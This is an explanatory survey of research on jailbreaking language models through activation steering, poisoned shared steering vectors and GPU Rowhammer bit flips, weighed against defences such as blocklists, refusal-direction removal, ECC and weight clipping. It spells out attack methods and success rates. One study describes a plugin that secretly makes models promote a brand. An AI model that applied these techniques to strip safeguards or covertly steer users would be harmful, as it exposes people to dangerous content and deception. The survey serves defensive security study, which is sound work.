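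Of the 1,000 features, 817 jailbroke the model on at least one request. The most effective worked on 35 of the 100 requests, so no feature came close to working on all of them.

### Why unrelated vectors weaken refusal

Harmful random vectors are unlikely to work by pointing against the refusal direction and cancelling it. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of around 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. A random vector as long as the activation itself would therefore change the refusal component by only about 1.6% of the activation's length.

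Korznikov and colleagues measured the same similarity for the 30 most harmful features and found a mean of 0.027, also close to zero. They conclude that steering interferes with how the model arrives at a refusal, rather than cancelling a refusal signal that already exists. This conclusion fits their finding that steering worked best in early and middle layers and much less well in later ones, where the signal should already have formed.

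The evidence is indirect, though, because the cosine describes the vector only at the layer where the service adds it. Later blocks could still turn the disturbance into a change along the refusal direction, and ruling that out would require reading the activations at later layers.

### Combining vectors into a general attack

Most vectors work on only a few requests, so the team averaged a few random vectors that had each broken the same request and tried the result on the other 99. The combined vector succeeded 50.4% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B and 63.4% on Falcon3 7B. The method did worse on Qwen 2.5 32B.

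These figures are not comparable with the earlier 4.6%, because the team tuned the steering strength of the combined attack to the request they started from, whereas they had previously held it at a moderate level. At the tuned strength, ordinary random vectors already succeeded about a quarter of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, so combining them only doubled the rate, but on Falcon3 it raised success from 5.7% to 63.4%. The average gain across models was about fourfold.

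Averaging the vectors presumably helps because it cancels their differences and keeps what they share, which is whatever weakened refusal. An attacker who can add vectors but not read activations may therefore not need a refusal direction computed elsewhere. The attacker does need a service that accepts arbitrary vectors and allows many attempts. An operator can disallow both, and the failed attempts would leave a conspicuous run of harmful requests in its logs.

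### The test on Goodfire's public service

Goodfire launched such a service, Ember, in December 2024. It let developers steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with autoencoder features, and Goodfire described it as the first hosted interface of its kind. According to its safety page, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before the release, and also filtered user inputs and model outputs.

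Korznikov and colleagues took a feature that had worked well in their own experiments, and whose label suggested only control over writing style, and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B through the service at its default settings. The model complied with harmful requests, sometimes after a disclaimer and sometimes by presenting the harmful material as fiction. The paper shows five requests and gives no success rate, so the test shows that this kind of attack could get through a commercial service, but not how often.

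In a notice dated February 2026, Goodfire says that it has deprecated the demonstration interface and its API, so that service is being withdrawn or has already closed. The company now offers a platform called Silico, and its *Build AI models the way you write software* invites customers to request access. The technique has not reached a technical limit, however. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes steering Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, in real time while it reasons.

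Neuronpedia, a platform for inspecting model internals, also offers public steering of chat and reasoning models at adjustable strength, and its documentation explains how users can upload their own vectors. The documentation's worked example uses a Gemma model with 2 billion weights that anyone can download, so an attacker would gain very little by jailbreaking it through the service. An operator that offered the same controls on a strong closed model would take a much larger risk.

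### Why a blocklist of dangerous features fails

Removing features with harmful labels, as Goodfire did, is a sensible precaution against the crudest misuse. But the most effective features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had harmless-sounding labels about ordinary language and style, so filtering by label would not have removed them.

An operator could instead ignore the labels and test each feature on harmful requests, since the features do differ in how dangerous they are. If all 1,000 had been equally dangerous, with an average of 4.6 successes per 100 requests, about 1% would have had no successes by chance, but 183 had none. However, banning every feature that had a success would remove 82% of those tested, and banning only the worst would leave hundreds that each work on at least one request.

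Testing on a small sample of requests would not reliably identify the dangerous features either. Korznikov and colleagues calculated how often a feature that broke a request in one category also broke a randomly chosen request in another. The probability was low, and often close to the rate for features in general, so a feature that breaks no fraud requests may still break malware requests. Likewise, the 183 features that broke none of the 100 requests at the one strength tested might break other requests, or the same ones at a different strength.

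Several permitted features can also add up to something close to a banned one, because an autoencoder has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. If customers may combine features, the operator has to check the total vector that reaches the model. If they may upload their own vectors, the operator has no catalogue of features to ban, and random vectors did about as well as features anyway. Filters on the finished reply avoid this problem because they do not depend on which vector produced it, but they also make mistakes.

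### When the operator's own steering helps a jailbreak

Steering can weaken refusals even when an attacker doesn't choose the vector. An operator might steer its own model to make it more useful and then serve it through an ordinary chat interface. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users with black-box access then try to jailbreak that model. They tested three fairly old models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, with two vectors that a developer might want to use.

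One vector made the model more compliant. To compute it, the team paired 100 harmless instructions with short openings that either refused or agreed, and extracted the main direction separating them. The other made the model answer in JSON, a structured data format that software can read. For this they compared requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, and averaged the difference to get a unit vector u. They then steered with

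h′ = h + (z̄ − h · u)u

where h is the activation and z̄ is the average component along u in requests that ask for JSON. Taking the dot product of h′ with u gives exactly z̄. The steering therefore moves the activation to a level along u that is normal for JSON requests, and no further.

Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points. But steering also raised the success rate of harmful requests sent without any jailbreak. On the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, compliance steering raised the rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2.

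The compliance result is unsurprising, since a vector that separates refusing from agreeing should be close to a refusal direction, and the developer is subtracting it. With Llama-3, the developer would have accepted a great deal of harm to stop the model refusing two harmless requests in a hundred. The JSON result is more worrying because nothing used to build that vector concerned safety. But a written instruction to use JSON might also weaken refusal, in which case part of the effect comes from the format rather than from steering.

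Jailbreak prompts succeeded more often against the steered models. Composition-of-Principles, an automated attack that rewrites a request using combinations of persuasive tactics, had a success rate against Llama-2 of 77% without steering, 95% with compliance steering and about 89% with JSON steering. Two other automated attacks also succeeded more often, but the team tested them on only 50 requests. One of them rose from 10% to 14% with JSON steering, a difference of two requests.

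A simple model explains how steering and prompting add up. Suppose that the model refuses when some score w · h exceeds a threshold. Steering changes the score to

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w · v is negative, steering moves every harmful request closer to the threshold. Suppose a request starts 5 units above it, and a jailbreak prompt and the steering each subtract 3. The model still refuses under either one alone, but answers when they are combined. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of a reply, where it normally starts to refuse or help. Their plot also shows harmful prompts drifting into the harmless region, but it is only an illustration, because the method used to reduce thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances.

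How large the damage looks depends on the judge. On harmful requests from another test set, SorryBench, the team measured refusals with a small classifier that recognises rejections and with a language model trained to decide whether a reply fulfils the request:

| Model | Judge | No steering | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Rejection classifier | 85% | 79% | 75% |
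| Llama-2-7B | Language model | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | Rejection classifier | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | Language model | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | Rejection classifier | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B | Language model | 90% | 68% | 85% |

The two judges give very different refusal rates for Llama-3 before any steering. The language model judge's figure of 86% is more believable, because the separate HarmBench classifier found harmful answers to only 2% of direct requests. Steering lowers refusal on every model according to both judges. But JSON steering lowers it by only 3 to 5 points according to the language model judge, so its main danger is that it makes jailbreaks more effective.

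The team also tried to make compliance steering safer on Llama-3 by computing the vector from a mixture of 50 harmless requests with agreeable openings and 50 harmful ones with refusals. The success rate of direct harmful requests fell from 36% with ordinary compliance steering to 5%, compared with 4% with no steering in that run. Under Composition-of-Principles, it fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% with no steering. The mixture therefore removed most of the increase in attack success caused by steering, but steering now prevented only one refusal per hundred harmless requests.

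### Which benign vectors are dangerous

An operator might steer for many things besides compliance and JSON. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, examined a wider range using a common method called contrastive activation addition. They showed a model multiple-choice questions about a trait, once with the answer that expresses the trait and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the difference between the activations at the answer letter. The traits concerned personality, opinions and attitudes to AI, and the six models had between 3 and 32 billion weights. None of the vectors was malicious. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* covers deliberate tampering with a vector.

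On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The changes often exceeded 30 points when the team added two simple jailbreak templates, and the largest were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50. One template forbade apologies and other refusal language, and the other made the model begin with a set sentence.

A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect attacks. Steering towards agreeableness tended to make attacks easier, as one might expect, but steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights made them harder. The latter also made Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests, so they had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

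Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with that direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vector changed the success of the set-sentence attack. The attack succeeded more often with vectors pointing against the refusal direction and less often with vectors pointing along it. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no relationship. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

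This can be true even though Korznikov found that the most harmful features barely overlap with refusal. Overlap may explain most of the differences between vectors that overlap with refusal to different degrees, while vectors with almost no overlap can still do harm by disturbing the model in other ways.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports that reading. When they removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If overlap were the whole cause, the change should have nearly disappeared. Other refusal directions may account for some of the remaining change, and later layers may recreate the removed component. Screening vectors for overlap with refusal therefore looks useful to operators, but not sufficient to catch every vector that makes attacks more likely to succeed.

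The paper also reports that larger models are more sensitive. Within the Qwen family, the average change under the refusal-suppression template grew steadily from 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 17.9 at 32 billion. Under the set-sentence template, it peaked at 20.6 points in the 14-billion model and fell to 12.7 in the largest. On plain requests it did not grow with size, and the largest Qwen model changed least. Size seems to make steered models in this family more vulnerable to jailbreak templates, but it's hard to conclude more, especially as Korznikov's combined vectors worked well on a 70-billion Llama and less well on a 32-billion Qwen.

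### Steering against over-refusal

Some of the most careful attempts to steer safely try to reduce over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. In the versions summarised here, each method also used examples or constraints meant to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

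The steering generally worked, and scores for general knowledge and arithmetic mostly held up. The team measured safety as the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 did not judge harmful, on JailbreakBench requests with and without jailbreak text in front of them:

| Model | Safe on plain requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Safe on jailbreaks, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
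| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 points | 55% | −30 to −19 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 points | 60% | −18 to −5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 points | 92% | −15 to −8 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 points | 60% | −16 to −10 points |

The ranges cover the five methods. On plain requests, most of the changes were small and not statistically significant, and some were improvements. This is evidence that steering towards helpfulness doesn't have to destroy a model's refusals, though it nearly did for Llama-3 in Xiong's experiment. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength and position of each vector to keep compliance with harmful requests low while raising it for harmless ones, whereas Xiong's team chose their strength mainly for the quality of harmless answers. These different criteria probably explain some of the difference between the results.

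Robustness to jailbreaks still fell with every method on every model. The tuning had used plain harmful requests, so nothing in it protected against disguised ones. In Qwen's activations, harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that pushes harmless-looking requests towards compliance will therefore tend to do the same to disguised harmful ones.

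The methods without explicit safety constraints gave similar results, so the constraints seem less valuable than their designers would hope. This also casts some doubt on Xiong's remedy, which mixed in refusals of harmful requests in much the same way. That remedy held up under one automated attack, but it was tested on only one model. Goyal and Daumé tested 2,500 combinations of 25 jailbreak texts and 100 requests, and their findings are a better guide to what an operator should expect.

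### Strength, coherence and newer models

A steered model can fail to give harmful answers because it refuses or because the steering has made its output incoherent. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, separated these cases by counting an answer only if a judge found it both harmful and reasonably coherent. They derived their vectors from a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code, so the vectors were not benign in origin. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and added the average difference back into the original. However, the study covers newer models than the other studies, including three from the Qwen3.5 family, and usefully varies the steering strength.

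On Qwen3.5-27B, the share of answers that were both coherent and harmful rose from 0.3% at the weakest steering strength to 37.4% at a moderate one, then fell to zero at the strongest. At the strongest setting, the average coherence score was 4 out of 100, and only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count. Korznikov's team saw a milder version of this in Falcon3, where harmful compliance peaked and then declined as the text became less coherent. Testing a vector only at high strength could therefore find no harmful answers even if the vector is dangerous at half that strength.

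Steering can also make replies less coherent, which limits its usefulness to an attacker. General benchmarks may understate this damage because multiple-choice tests such as MMLU require only a letter, not a page of connected instructions. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an independent comparison of Goodfire's automatic steering with ordinary prompting on two Llama models, found that steering made replies less coherent and produced less of the intended behaviour. Korznikov's experiments counted harmful replies only if they were coherent, but those replies may still have been inaccurate or incomplete.

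The newer Qwen3.5 models were also vulnerable. With the insecure-code vector, coherent harmful answers to one set of requests rose from almost nothing to 18% in the 4-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 9-billion model and 23% in the 27-billion model. On another set, the 9-billion model had the highest rate, at 40%. Cao and colleagues also tried vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code, which did not cause comparable harm. The vector's direction clearly matters, although Korznikov's results with random vectors show that a vector can cause harm without having a harmful origin. An operator that lets customers adjust the steering strength needs to test each vector across the whole permitted range, with jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests.

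## Poisoned steering vectors supplied by a third party

An attacker without access to a running model may still persuade its operator to install a harmful steering vector. Steering vectors are small files that people share, and someone who downloads one to make a model answer in Spanish has little reason to suspect that it also weakens refusals. Xiong and colleagues found that vectors made without harmful intent can weaken refusals too, but in this attack the supplier intends that effect.

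*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) described an early version of this attack. Wang and Shu computed vectors from the difference in activations between a safety-trained model and an unaligned one, then added them to the safety-trained model's activations as it ran. On a standard set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 76% to 48% for Llama-2-7B and from 82% to 2% for Vicuna-7B. These figures probably overstate the harm, because Wang and Shu detected refusals by searching for key phrases and found that some answers had little practical use.

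In their scenario, the attacker publishes the whole compromised model, as a download or a web service. One countermeasure they suggest is to check a model for extra files before deploying it, but that doesn't help a user who deliberately downloaded the extra file.

### What the victim receives

Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues studied this second situation in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026). Their attacker needs full access to a copy of the victim's model, which anyone can get if the model is open-weight, but no access to the victim's machine. The attacker publishes a bundle containing pairs of example texts, the vector computed from them, a recommended steering strength, and a certificate that the vector matches the texts.

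A careful user recomputes the vector, reads the texts, and tests the vector on harmless prompts to check that it has the labelled effect. If everything looks right, the user deploys it at the recommended strength. From then on, anyone who can talk to the model can send it a plain harmful request, with no jailbreak text for an input filter to detect.

A certificate that a steering vector was computed correctly does not protect against this attack, because the attacker tampers with the texts first and then computes the vector correctly from them. Like the refusal direction, the vector is a difference in means, here between the model's activations on texts with the target attribute and on texts without it. The certificate shows only that repeating this calculation on the same texts and model gives the same vector.

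Similarly, a digital signature can show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not protect users if the publisher is the attacker. It would still stop someone from replacing an honest publisher's file. However, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source steering libraries and found no signatures or file-integrity checks in any of them. Four could run arbitrary code when loading a file, which would let an attacker do far more than weaken refusals.

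People already share vectors in this way. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts ready-made vectors for Llama 3, Mixtral and other open models, and llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, can load them. Aidakhmetov and colleagues say that vector sharing is still small compared with model sharing, and they do not report finding a poisoned vector in circulation.

### How one vector can do two things

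Let r̂ be the reversed refusal direction, so that adding it makes refusal less likely. Steering with a vector v at strength α changes an activation's component along r̂ by α(v · r̂), and the same formula applies to any other direction. A single vector can have large components along both r̂ and a direction that represents "answer in Spanish", so adding it pushes the model both towards Spanish and away from refusal.

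A model's training does not guarantee that the direction for a harmless attribute is perpendicular to the refusal direction, r̂. The average also includes anything else that consistently differs between the two sets of texts, even if it is unrelated to the attribute. In the experiments, the clean vectors were nearly perpendicular to r̂, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10 in magnitude. Tampering raised these to between 0.22 and 0.59. The vectors' lengths stayed about the same in seven of eight cases, so the harm came mainly from the change in direction.

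A user who tests the vector on harmless prompts is unlikely to notice the poisoning. The model would not refuse those prompts anyway, so pushing it further from refusal has little visible effect.

### What the poisoned vectors did

The team tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for four attributes: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lowercase and using bold text. They ran the attack on each of the eight model-attribute pairs with three different random seeds, and tested the steered models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Three language models judged the replies to harmful requests by majority vote, counting incoherent or off-topic replies as safe. All three agreed on 96% of replies, so the choice of judge made little difference, although they could all make the same mistakes.

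Poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 20% to 55%, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than clean vectors at the same strength. The largest increase was for the lowercase vector on Llama, from 4% to 55%, though the rate varied considerably between seeds. Clean vectors stayed below 11% for seven of the eight pairs.

Poisoning left the advertised behaviour largely intact. For six pairs, the share of harmless replies that showed it changed by no more than 7 percentage points, and for the other two it rose by 8 and 11 points. A careful user would have rejected one of the eight bundles anyway, because on Gemma even the clean lowercase vector produced lowercase text only 14% of the time.

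In the main experiments, the team added the vector only while the model processed the prompt. When they kept adding it throughout the reply, at lower strengths, two pairs they retested still showed large increases, from 2% to 43% and from 6% to 40%.

These results are close to a best case for the attacker, because the team tried a few steering strengths and used whichever gave the highest success rate. That is fair if users follow the bundle's recommendation, but those who choose their own strength might see less harm. Both models are also small. Few people would need these vectors, since a user can get Spanish or lowercase text by asking. The threat is greater for traits that are hard to control by prompting, but the team did not test any.

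### Removing the refusal component

If the harm comes from the vector's component along r̂, a user can subtract that component before installing the vector:

v_clean = v − (v · r̂) r̂

This is the same calculation as directional ablation, applied to the supplied vector instead of the model's activations. Suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 1). The component of v along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂ because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The result is the same whether r̂ points towards refusal or away from it.

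Adding the cleaned vector leaves the model's own refusal signal in place. An activation of (5, 2) has a component of 4.6 along r̂. Adding the original v would raise this to 6.6, but adding the cleaned vector gives (5.8, 1.4), whose component along r̂ is still 4.6.

The toy vector loses more than half its length because it lies so close to r̂. The real poisoned vectors are less closely aligned with r̂, so cleaning would shorten them by only about 2% to 19%, which helps explain why they still worked after cleaning. The share of harmless replies with the advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 percentage points.

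On average, cleaning closed about 82% of the gap in attack success between poisoned and clean vectors. For example, if a clean vector had a success rate of 5% and a poisoned one 45%, cleaning would lower the poisoned vector's rate to about 12%. In three of the eight pairs, attack success fell to the clean vector's level or below. Cleaning had little effect on the clean vectors in seven of the eight pairs, so users could clean every vector they download without first identifying the poisoned ones.

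Estimating r̂ requires read access to activations, which anyone running an open model has. A customer who uploads a vector to a hosted service normally lacks it, but the operator could clean uploaded vectors before applying them.

### When the standard direction is the wrong one

The defence also assumes that one direction captures refusal. The experiment made this assumption easy to satisfy because the attacker aligned the vector with r̂ and the defender then removed the same r̂. A cleaned vector could still suppress refusal through other directions, such as those that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

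Honest vectors provide a harder test, since nobody has deliberately aligned them with r̂. As Li and colleagues found, the same operation removes only a small part of such vectors' effect on attack success. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried it on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. These are their attack success rates, averaged over the three traits and over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak:

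| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction undid about 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase caused by steering. These figures are far below 82%, probably because much of the harm done by unpoisoned vectors lies along other directions. The 82% figure therefore measures how well cleaning reverses one particular attack, not whether a cleaned vector is safe. Cleaning might undo much less of an attack aimed at a different direction.

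For the last column, Li and Kasneci used gradients to search for a direction whose removal from the steering vector would restore refusals of harmful requests, while limiting any change in the intended behaviour and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. One direction was enough, since in a test on Qwen 7B, removing two learned directions lowered attack success by only about two more points and eliminated more than half of the intended effect. Removing four or eight did not lower attack success further. The simpler defence may therefore be weak more because it removes the wrong direction than because it removes only one. The learned version requires deeper access, and they tested it only on vectors that had not been poisoned.

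Aidakhmetov and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker only for the lowercase vector on Llama. They assumed that the user rejects any vector whose cosine similarity with r̂ exceeds a limit, so the attacker has to stay below it. Attack success fell from 55% to 8% with a limit of 0.30, and to 6% with a limit of 0.10, close to the clean vector's 4%.

This is good evidence that an attacker cannot achieve much with a small, hidden component along r̂, at least for that pair. But the restricted attacker was still aiming at r̂, so the test does not show what would happen with another direction. A safe limit may also differ between models. Under the limit of 0.30, the vector had an actual cosine similarity of only 0.21 and did little harm, whereas in the main experiment a vector at about 0.22 raised attack success by at least 19 points on a different pair.

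### Checks that do not need the refusal direction

A user who cannot read activations can still send the model harmful requests with the vector on and off, and compare how often it refuses. This takes few requests. If a vector lets through 20% of them, the lowest rate among the poisoned vectors, the chance that the model refuses 20 in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, assuming the requests are independent. Clean vectors also let some harmful requests through, so telling them from poisoned ones would take a larger sample. But the user can reject a vector that clearly weakens refusal, whether or not the supplier intended it to. The test should also include jailbreak prompts.

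Inspecting the example texts is less reliable. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag texts that looked harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts used as a check and none of the clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones. Since the model flagged no clean texts, a user could reasonably reject a whole bundle over a single flagged text. But the 960 texts came from 24 poisoned datasets, so at least seven datasets had no flagged texts. An attacker could also run the same check before publishing and replace any flagged texts.

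Users who have the texts and can read activations could compute the vector differently. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples used to compute vectors for six traits. They inserted random text, swapped labels or substituted examples of another trait. Steering mostly still worked when up to 10% to 20% of the examples were corrupted. Beyond that, substituted examples could weaken the intended trait and introduce the other one.

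Replacing the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre usually removed most of the damage. But when the two traits were similar, it sometimes gave less weight to the genuine examples instead of the corrupt ones, which increased the damage. Anderson and colleagues did not test it against texts altered to weaken refusal. It would probably help less against an attacker who changed most of the texts slightly, because few of them would be far from the centre. Writing new example texts avoids the problem altogether, and the vectors in the poisoning experiments needed only 20 pairs each.

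Testing refusals also misses vectors that do other kinds of harm. Yan and colleagues built a steering plugin that made models refuse more harmful requests, as advertised, but also promoted a chosen brand. On Llama 3.1 8B, one version raised refusals of harmful requests from 84% to 98%. It also raised the share of replies to neutral consumer questions that mentioned Coca-Cola from 27% to 98%. A user who tested only refusals would have concluded that the plugin made the model safer. Comparing answers to ordinary questions with and without the plugin could expose the promotion, but only if the user asked about the right kind of product.

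## Changing a small part of the weights

A poisoned steering vector does not change the weights, so an operator can undo the damage by removing the vector. Other attackers change a small part of the weights, which affects every later request until somebody reloads or retrains the model. In one published attack, a cloud customer flips at most 25 bits of another customer's model. In another, a participant who holds a few middle layers during training plants a hidden trigger in the model.

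### Memory faults on a shared graphics card

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of memory very often can drain charge from the rows beside it, until a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. This fault, called Rowhammer, can let a program alter memory that it has no permission to change. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced it for the first time in the memory of a graphics card (GPU), the kind of processor that runs most language models. They used it to lower the accuracy of another user's neural network.

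*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024; revised October 2025) uses the same kind of fault to jailbreak language models. The victim is a company running a safety-trained model on a rented GPU, and the attacker rents time on the same GPU. The two take turns using it, but their data can stay in its memory between turns. The attacker has only an ordinary user's permissions, and the operating system is working properly.

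The attacker must also know the model's architecture and weights, which is plausible if the company serves an open-weight model. The GPU's error correction must be off, and the platform must move idle customers' data out of GPU memory and back. Finally, the attacker must already share a GPU with the victim.

To choose which bits to flip, an attacker needs the target model itself or a close relative of it. When bits chosen using one model were flipped in another, the attack success rate was 70% if the two models differed only in the last stage of safety training, and 49% if they shared only an architecture and initial training. For two less closely related pairs it was 20% and 16%, but the untouched target models already answered 18% and 14% of the same requests, so the flips had almost no effect.

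### Why a single bit can matter

Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m, known as the mantissa. Apart from special cases such as zero, the weight is

w = ±(1 + m/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

Coalson and colleagues give the example of a weight of about −0.109, which is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Flipping one of its mantissa bits gives −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.117. Flipping its highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent and gives −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168.

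Flipping a mantissa bit changes a weight by at most half its size, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply it by 65,536. A weight that large can dominate every sum it is part of, so a few flips can noticeably change the model's behaviour. The largest jumps also do the most damage to the model's other abilities, and an attacker who wants useful answers has to avoid that damage.

Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent, so flipping a bit can only change them within a fixed range. On one Vicuna model, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time with 8-bit integers, compared with 89% to 93% with floating-point formats. The unmodified model answered about 12% of the requests, so the integer format made the attack less effective but did not prevent it. The team notes that further flips might raise the success rate.

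*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu et al., 2025) reports that flipping one bit in a compressed model file can be enough to make the model produce harmful text. However, average accuracy after those flips was 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. The flips mostly damage the model's general abilities rather than specifically removing its safeguards, so its operator would probably notice.

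### What the altered models did

In simulation, where Coalson's team could flip any bit they liked, 5 to 25 flips gave success rates of 80% to 98% on ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. These are the averages for 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with other attacks for comparison:

| Attack | Success rate | Change in general accuracy | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | None | None |
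| Adversarial suffix in the prompt | 51.9% | None | None |
| Adapted earlier bit-flip method | 67.3% | −15.5 points | 11 |
| PrisonBreak | 89.6% | −2.3 points | 18 |
| Weight edit that removes the refusal direction | 79.8% | −0.2 points | 4.6 billion |

The figure for the earlier bit-flip method is probably too high. The models it altered often began their replies with "Sure" and then repeated themselves, and the judge tended to count such replies as harmful because they did not refuse. PrisonBreak had this problem much less often. It also reduced accuracy only slightly on average, though scores on grade-school arithmetic fell by 5.6 points.

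Larger models were not consistently harder to jailbreak. More elaborate safety training made jailbreaking slightly harder. Vicuna models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, needed 5 to 20 flips, while models with more elaborate safety training needed 13 to 25.

The team then carried out the attack on an Nvidia A6000 card. In the memory they examined, they could flip only ten bits, and only two of those lined up with a useful part of a stored weight. Because the platform kept moving the model out of memory and back, they could reuse those two bits to change different weights. They changed 19 to 25 weights in each of five models, with success rates of 69% to 91% and an average accuracy loss of 3.3 points. The attack therefore works on real hardware, but it relied on memory swapping that not every operator will use.

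The altered models still showed the refusal signal that other jailbreaks suppress. On Vicuna-13B, an adversarial suffix lowered the cosine similarity between the activations for harmful requests and the refusal direction. After the bit flips, the similarity stayed close to its normal value, but the model still answered the requests. The paper suggests that the flips strengthen activations associated with responding, although it does not test this directly.

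If that explanation is right, the flips overpower the refusal signal or change how later layers use it, and a monitor could still detect the signal. But the published comparison covers only one model.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits alongside the data. In a common design, any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the stored pattern is still closest to the original, so the hardware can repair it. If two flip, the stored pattern may be equally close to several valid patterns, so the hardware can only report an error. If three flip, it may be closest to a wrong pattern, and the hardware then changes the data to match that pattern without reporting an error.

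PrisonBreak works only when ECC is off. According to Coalson and colleagues, operators often leave it off because it can take up to 6% of memory and slow the card by up to 10%. SecurityWeek reported in July 2025 that Nvidia had recommended ECC in response to GPUHammer. That was good advice against isolated flips, but consumer cards do not have ECC, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*.

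In August 2026, the Toronto group behind GPUHammer showed that ECC was not enough to stop Rowhammer attacks. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the group's new attack used an ordinary program to take control of the host computer with ECC on. It worked on four Nvidia workstation cards, including the A6000. CyberInsider reports 387 double-bit errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and two triple-bit errors that it repaired wrongly.

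These counts suggest that PrisonBreak would be difficult to repeat under ECC. The attacker would have to change about 20 particular weights without setting off an alarm, and silent errors were rare. But someone who controls the host computer doesn't need to flip individual bits, because they can rewrite or copy the model.

A co-tenant who doesn't control the host may still be able to change the weights however they like, not just flip a few bits. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes an attack from April 2026 that corrupts the tables governing access to GPU memory. An ordinary program can then read and write anywhere in that memory.

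Memory makers could also add hardware that counts accesses to each row or refreshes threatened rows sooner. *GPUThor* (2026) lists many such designs and notes that nobody has worked out how much they would slow GPUs or how much storage they would need. For now, the most reliable way for an operator to avoid the problem is not to share a card with strangers, though this leaves some of the card's capacity idle. It's unclear how many kinds of card are vulnerable. SecurityWeek explains that GPU memory is soldered in place, so researchers have to buy a whole card for each test.

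### Checking the weights and the answers

An operator can also look for changes in the weights. One way is to compare a short fingerprint of the weights in memory with that of the original file. Any accidental change will almost certainly alter a good fingerprint, and reloading the model removes the flips. But checking billions of weights takes time, and an attacker can use the model between checks. Coalson and colleagues say that existing methods either protect the whole model with high overhead or monitor only the weights that matter most for ordinary accuracy, which may not be the ones a jailbreak changes.

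Another approach is weight clipping, in which the operator forces every weight back into its layer's original range before each answer. On three models, this cut the average attack success rate from 87% to about 10%, close to the rate for untouched models. Flips chosen to stay within the permitted ranges raised the rate to 70%.

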